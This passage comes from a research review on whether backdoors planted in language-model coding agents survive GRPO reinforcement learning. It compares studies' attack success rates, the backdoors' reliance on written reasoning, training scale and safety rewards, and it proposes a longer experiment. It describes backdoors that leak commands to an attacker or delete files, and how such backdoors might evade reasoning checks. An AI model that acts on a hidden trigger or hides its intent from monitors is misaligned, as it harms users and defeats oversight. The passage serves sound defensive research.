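| 9B | After 12 GRPO steps | 34.9 | 48.6 | 82.2% |
| 9B | After 22 GRPO steps | 36.5 | 47.3 | 83.8% |

The paper's claim that GRPO recovered most or all of the lost performance is fair for the 4B model, but the 9B model's averages barely moved. For the 9B model, the claim depends on leaving out runs that hit the time limit. Without those runs, its score on terminal tasks rose from 50.5 to 57.8, above the original model's 51.3. But the two sets of averages imply that at least 37% of its terminal runs still timed out after 22 steps, and a user would count those as failures.

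The ASR figures come from five code repositories not seen in training, with up to 20 runs in each. The post-SFT figures are based on 90 runs of the 4B model and 97 of the 9B model, so the standard error of a change is about 3 percentage points at 4B and 5 at 9B. A loss of ten points or more would probably have been visible, but a smaller one could have been missed. The 4B model's ASR also started so close to 100% that it had little room to rise.

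Another reason for caution is that the team used two different harnesses (the software that supplies an agent's tools and runs its commands). GRPO and both benchmarks used Terminus 2, while the SFT examples and the ASR tests used Claude Code. Some of the recovery may therefore come from the 4B model getting used to Terminus 2, and any effect of GRPO on the backdoor might have been larger if the team had measured it there too.

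The researchers also took the role of the attacker during GRPO, rather than that of an unsuspecting developer. An attacker can stop training whenever the backdoor looks strong and release that checkpoint, whereas a developer who inherits the model will train for as long as its performance keeps improving.

### A backdoor that depends on written reasoning

The examples that implanted the backdoor included reasoning in which the model notes the trigger and decides to act on it. When Syros and colleagues left this reasoning out, the ASR on new repositories fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the 4B model and from 84.1% to 0.0% for the 9B model. On held-out tasks similar to the training tasks, the 4B model's ASR also fell, to 1.6%, but the 9B model's was still 60.9%. The 9B model could therefore learn the behaviour without written reasoning in its training examples, but it needed that reasoning to carry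 the behaviour over to unfamiliar code.

Long RLVR runs change how a model reasons, so they could break a backdoor that works through a particular line of reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses, for example, grew from hundreds of tokens to many thousands during training.

A simple calculation shows what the outcome depends on. Let *n* be the share of triggered runs in which the model's reasoning notes the trigger, *a* the rate of the backdoor behaviour in those runs, and *b* the rate in the others. Then:

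ASR = *n* × *a* + (1 − *n*) × *b*

If *n* is 96%, *a* is 99% and *b* is zero, the ASR is 95%. If RLVR then halves *n*, the ASR also halves, to about 48%. But if the model has also learned a direct route, so that *b* is 60%, halving *n* lowers the ASR only from 97% to 79%.

The value of *b* for the main models cannot be inferred from the experiment without the reasoning, because that experiment changed the training examples rather than what the models wrote when they saw the trigger. A model could need the reasoning to learn a general rule, then follow the rule without writing the reasoning out. The distilled models in *Sleeper Agents* show that a backdoor can work without a scratchpad, although their training examples contained no reasoning.

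There are also reasons to expect *n* not to fall. If the trigger never appears in training, the model is never rewarded or penalized for noting it, so only side effects can change how often the model does so. Longer reasoning also gives the model more chances to mention the trigger. An agent with a 10% chance of noting the trigger at each of 20 turns will note it at least once in 88% of runs.

If the trigger does appear, GRPO gives the same advantage to the reasoning and to the action that follows. Another of Syros and colleagues' backdoors makes the agent delete its working files, which ruins the task, so training should discourage both the deletion and the sentence before it. The hook that leaks commands leaves the task intact, so an outcome reward would not consistently encourage or discourage the hook or the reasoning before it.

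None of these experiments tests large-scale training of reasoning models. Training for 22 steps is too short to show what happens when RLVR substantially rewrites the chain of thought. Lai and colleagues' Qwen experiments cut responses off at 640 tokens, and the remaining studies did not use models with long written reasoning.

### How small the experiments are

The next table lists the settings of the five studies that applied GRPO to a model with an implanted behaviour. In all five studies, the researchers ran the training themselves, but they played different roles. Dashes mark missing figures.

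| Study | Model size | Task and length limit | GRPO steps | KL coefficient | Role of trainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syros and colleagues | 4B, 9B | Multi-step coding, 32,768-token context | 12, 22 | 0 | Attacker |
| Zhan and colleagues | 3B, 7B, 30B | Coding in up to 15 turns, 24,000 tokens | 150 | 0.001 | Developer |
| Hu and colleagues | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B | One shell command, 3,584 tokens | about 60 | 0.02 | Developer |
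| Lai and colleagues, Qwen | 8B | Questions, 640 tokens | 240 to 600 | 0.04 | Developer |
| Lai and colleagues, Haiku | — | Questions | 100 to 313 | — | Developer |
| Boisvert and colleagues | 7B | Customer service with tools | three passes over 200 tasks | — | Developer |

Documented large runs are far longer. DeepSeek-R1-Zero has 671 billion parameters, and its responses were capped at 32,768 tokens at first and 65,536 later. Its training took 10,400 steps and about 198 hours on 512 GPUs, or roughly 101,000 GPU-hours. By comparison, Hu and colleagues needed eight or nine hours on four GPUs for each model, or at most 36 GPU-hours.

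Like DeepSeek, other developers have used large amounts of compute for reinforcement learning. The Allen Institute for AI later extended the reinforcement learning of its 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model by another 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours. Even ProRL, which trained a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, used about 16,000 GPU-hours over more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems.

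The gap is narrower when measured in rollouts. Lai and colleagues' main Haiku run produced about 160,000 rollouts, based on its listed settings, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training produced 5.3 million, 33 times as many. Syros and colleagues' 4B model produced only 768.

### Longer training

A longer run moves the model further from its starting point and gives side effects more time to build up. The number of updates times the learning rate is a rough measure of how far the model could move.

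| Run | Updates × learning rate |
|---|---|
| Syros and colleagues | 0.00001 to 0.00002 |
| Zhan and colleagues | at most 0.00008 |
| Hu and colleagues | about 0.005 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | about 0.03 |

By this measure, the models in the two studies of multi-step coding agents barely drifted. Hu and colleagues' models drifted much further, because they were trained with a higher learning rate and four times on each batch. GRPO also lowered the ASR most often in that study, which would make sense if drift gradually erodes backdoors. But those models also differed in other ways. For example, they were smaller and had acquired the backdoor in pretraining.

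Extrapolating from short runs gives almost no guidance about long ones. Most of the changes without the trigger were smaller than 0.3 in log-odds. Suppose a run of 150 steps changes a backdoor's log-odds by 0.3, and consider DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run, which was about 69 times as long. If every 150 steps changed the log-odds in the same direction, the total change would be about 21, enough to eliminate almost any backdoor or make it almost certain to activate. If the directions were random, the total would typically be about 2.5, which would take an ASR of 50% to either 8% or 92%. If the measured changes were mostly noise, there might be no real drift.

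A KL penalty may not prevent such drift in a large run. DeepSeek-AI repeatedly replaced the reference model from which the penalty measures drift, and Olmo 3's training used no KL penalty.

The evidence weakly suggests that longer runs erode backdoors more. Zhan and colleagues leave open whether longer training would eliminate their backdoors.

### More varied tasks

Large runs mix maths, code, search and other tasks, often in several environments. A trigger made of ordinary text is therefore more likely to appear in training, where the reward would act on the backdoor directly.

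A backdoor in an agent may work better in some harnesses than in others. Syros and colleagues took models whose SFT examples came from Claude Code and tested them in two other harnesses without further training. The 4B model's ASR was 97% in Claude Code, 74% in Pi and 37% in Codex CLI. The 9B model's was 91%, 77% and 63%. They also built a version that activated only when a particular Claude Code tool was available, and its ASR was zero without the tool, even when the trigger phrase was present. A developer who trains in one harness could therefore include the trigger phrase by chance and still never see the backdoor behaviour.

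When a backdoored behaviour earns reward, more varied training probably helps it spread. Lai and colleagues found more calls to the attacker's server on unfamiliar questions after they broadened the training data, and van der Weij and colleagues predict that variety favours strategies that work across environments. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the added questions were also harder and the prediction has not yet been tested on backdoors.

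More varied training might erode a backdoor more, even if its trigger never appears during training. Zhan and colleagues found that SFT on new coding sessions removed much more of a backdoor than further SFT on the old ones. But the new sessions were failed attempts and the old ones were successes, so novelty may not be the reason. Reinforcement learning may also behave differently from SFT.

### Larger models

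*Sleeper Agents* and Hu and colleagues both found that larger models had higher ASRs after training. This is the most consistent sign that large runs might preserve backdoors better than small ones, but the evidence is still fairly weak. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is about 170 times as large as Hu and colleagues' largest model. They expect production-scale models to be at least as vulnerable as the ones they tested, and say the most consequential question their work leaves open is how persistence scales.

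Other studies add little support. Syros and colleagues' two models hardly changed during GRPO, so they show no effect of size on persistence. Boisvert and colleagues applied GRPO to only one model size. When they implanted the backdoor in several sizes, the ASR before any further training was 47% in the 3B model and above 99% in the 7B, 14B and 32B models. Larger models therefore learned the backdoor at least as easily, but this does not show how reinforcement learning would affect it afterwards.

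Model size could also change how a backdoor works. Syros and colleagues' 9B model learned part of the behaviour without written reasoning, while their 4B model learned almost none of it that way. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but if the pattern holds, backdoors in much larger models may depend less on the chain of thought and be less affected when RLVR changes it.

### More chances to sample a rare behaviour

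The number of times a dormant backdoor shows up in training is easy to estimate:

expected cases = rollouts × share of prompts with the trigger × rate of the behaviour on those prompts

If a trigger appears in 1% of prompts and elicits a behaviour 0.1% of the time, a run of 38,400 rollouts, like the one in which Lai and colleagues' weaker implant failed to grow, would produce an average of 0.4 cases. A run of 5.3 million would produce 53. A large run can therefore reinforce behaviours that a small experiment might never encounter.

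This is a strong argument that small experiments understate the risk from dormant backdoors that earn reward, but the size of the effect is much less clear. The 53 cases would be spread over 10,400 steps, or about one every 200, and other updates could undo each small gain before the next case.

If a backdoor lowers the reward and sometimes activates without its trigger, a large run would also penalise it more often. This might only make the backdoor less likely to activate without its trigger, rather than remove it.

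### Rewards that include safety

Developers rarely train commercial reasoning models with rewards for correct answers alone. DeepSeek-R1's final stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps, and the last 400 added general prompts with rewards from models of human preferences, including one for safety. These rewards can penalise a harmful act even if it does not affect the answer.

The evidence suggests that training weakens backdoors when the behaviour is visibly harmful and the safety prompts resemble the triggered ones. This evidence is moderately strong for harmful replies. Clean preference-based PPO suppressed the backdoor in all four models in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, although *Sleeper Agents* had mixed results. The evidence is weak for tool calls that look like ordinary work. Claude Haiku 4.5's earlier safety training stopped it from copying an advertisement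 but not from sending prompts to the attacker.

Developers can also check a reasoning model's written reasoning for signs of a backdoor, because Syros and colleagues' agents mention the trigger in writing before they act. A reward that penalised such reasoning would work best if the behaviour depended entirely on it. If the model could also produce the behaviour without that reasoning, the penalty might remove the warning without removing the behaviour.

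### A more informative test

A useful experiment would track a backdoor through a long training run and measure it often enough to see when it changes. It could start from a reasoning model with a published training recipe, such as Olmo 3, and use a harmless behaviour like the sentence about penguins.

The experiment would need a clean copy of the model, a copy with an ASR of around 60%, and a copy with a dormant backdoor and an ASR of around 0.1%. All three would then go through the same reinforcement learning for at least 2,000 steps. The clean copy would show whether the behaviour can arise without an implant and whether the backdoor affects how much the model learns. A second version could add the trigger to a small share of the training prompts.

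Researchers would save a checkpoint every 100 steps and measure the ASR per response, not only Pass@32. With one response to each of 4,000 triggered prompts, an ASR of 60% would have a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points. Measuring the dormant backdoor would require more responses, because a rate of 0.1% would produce only about four cases. Ten responses per prompt would produce about 40 cases, and an increase to 80 would be more than three standard errors. Testing at 20 checkpoints would take 800,000 responses, so it might make sense to test the dormant copy less often.

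At each checkpoint, the researchers should also record how often the reasoning mentions the trigger. They could then delete the sentence that mentions it, let the model continue, and see whether it still shows the behaviour. This would estimate *b* directly and show whether a change in ASR comes from the reasoning or from what follows it.

Several random seeds are essential, because both Hu and colleagues and Lai and colleagues found that results varied widely between seeds. But five seeds for each of three copies would mean 15 runs. If each run took 16,000 GPU-hours, as ProRL did, the total would be 240,000 GPU-hours, more than twice what DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run used.

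The researchers could save compute by running every seed for 500 steps and continuing only one or two seeds per copy to the end. They could also implant several unrelated harmless backdoors in the same model, so that each run yields several measurements. The backdoors might interfere with one another, which the researchers could check by training one copy with a single backdoor.
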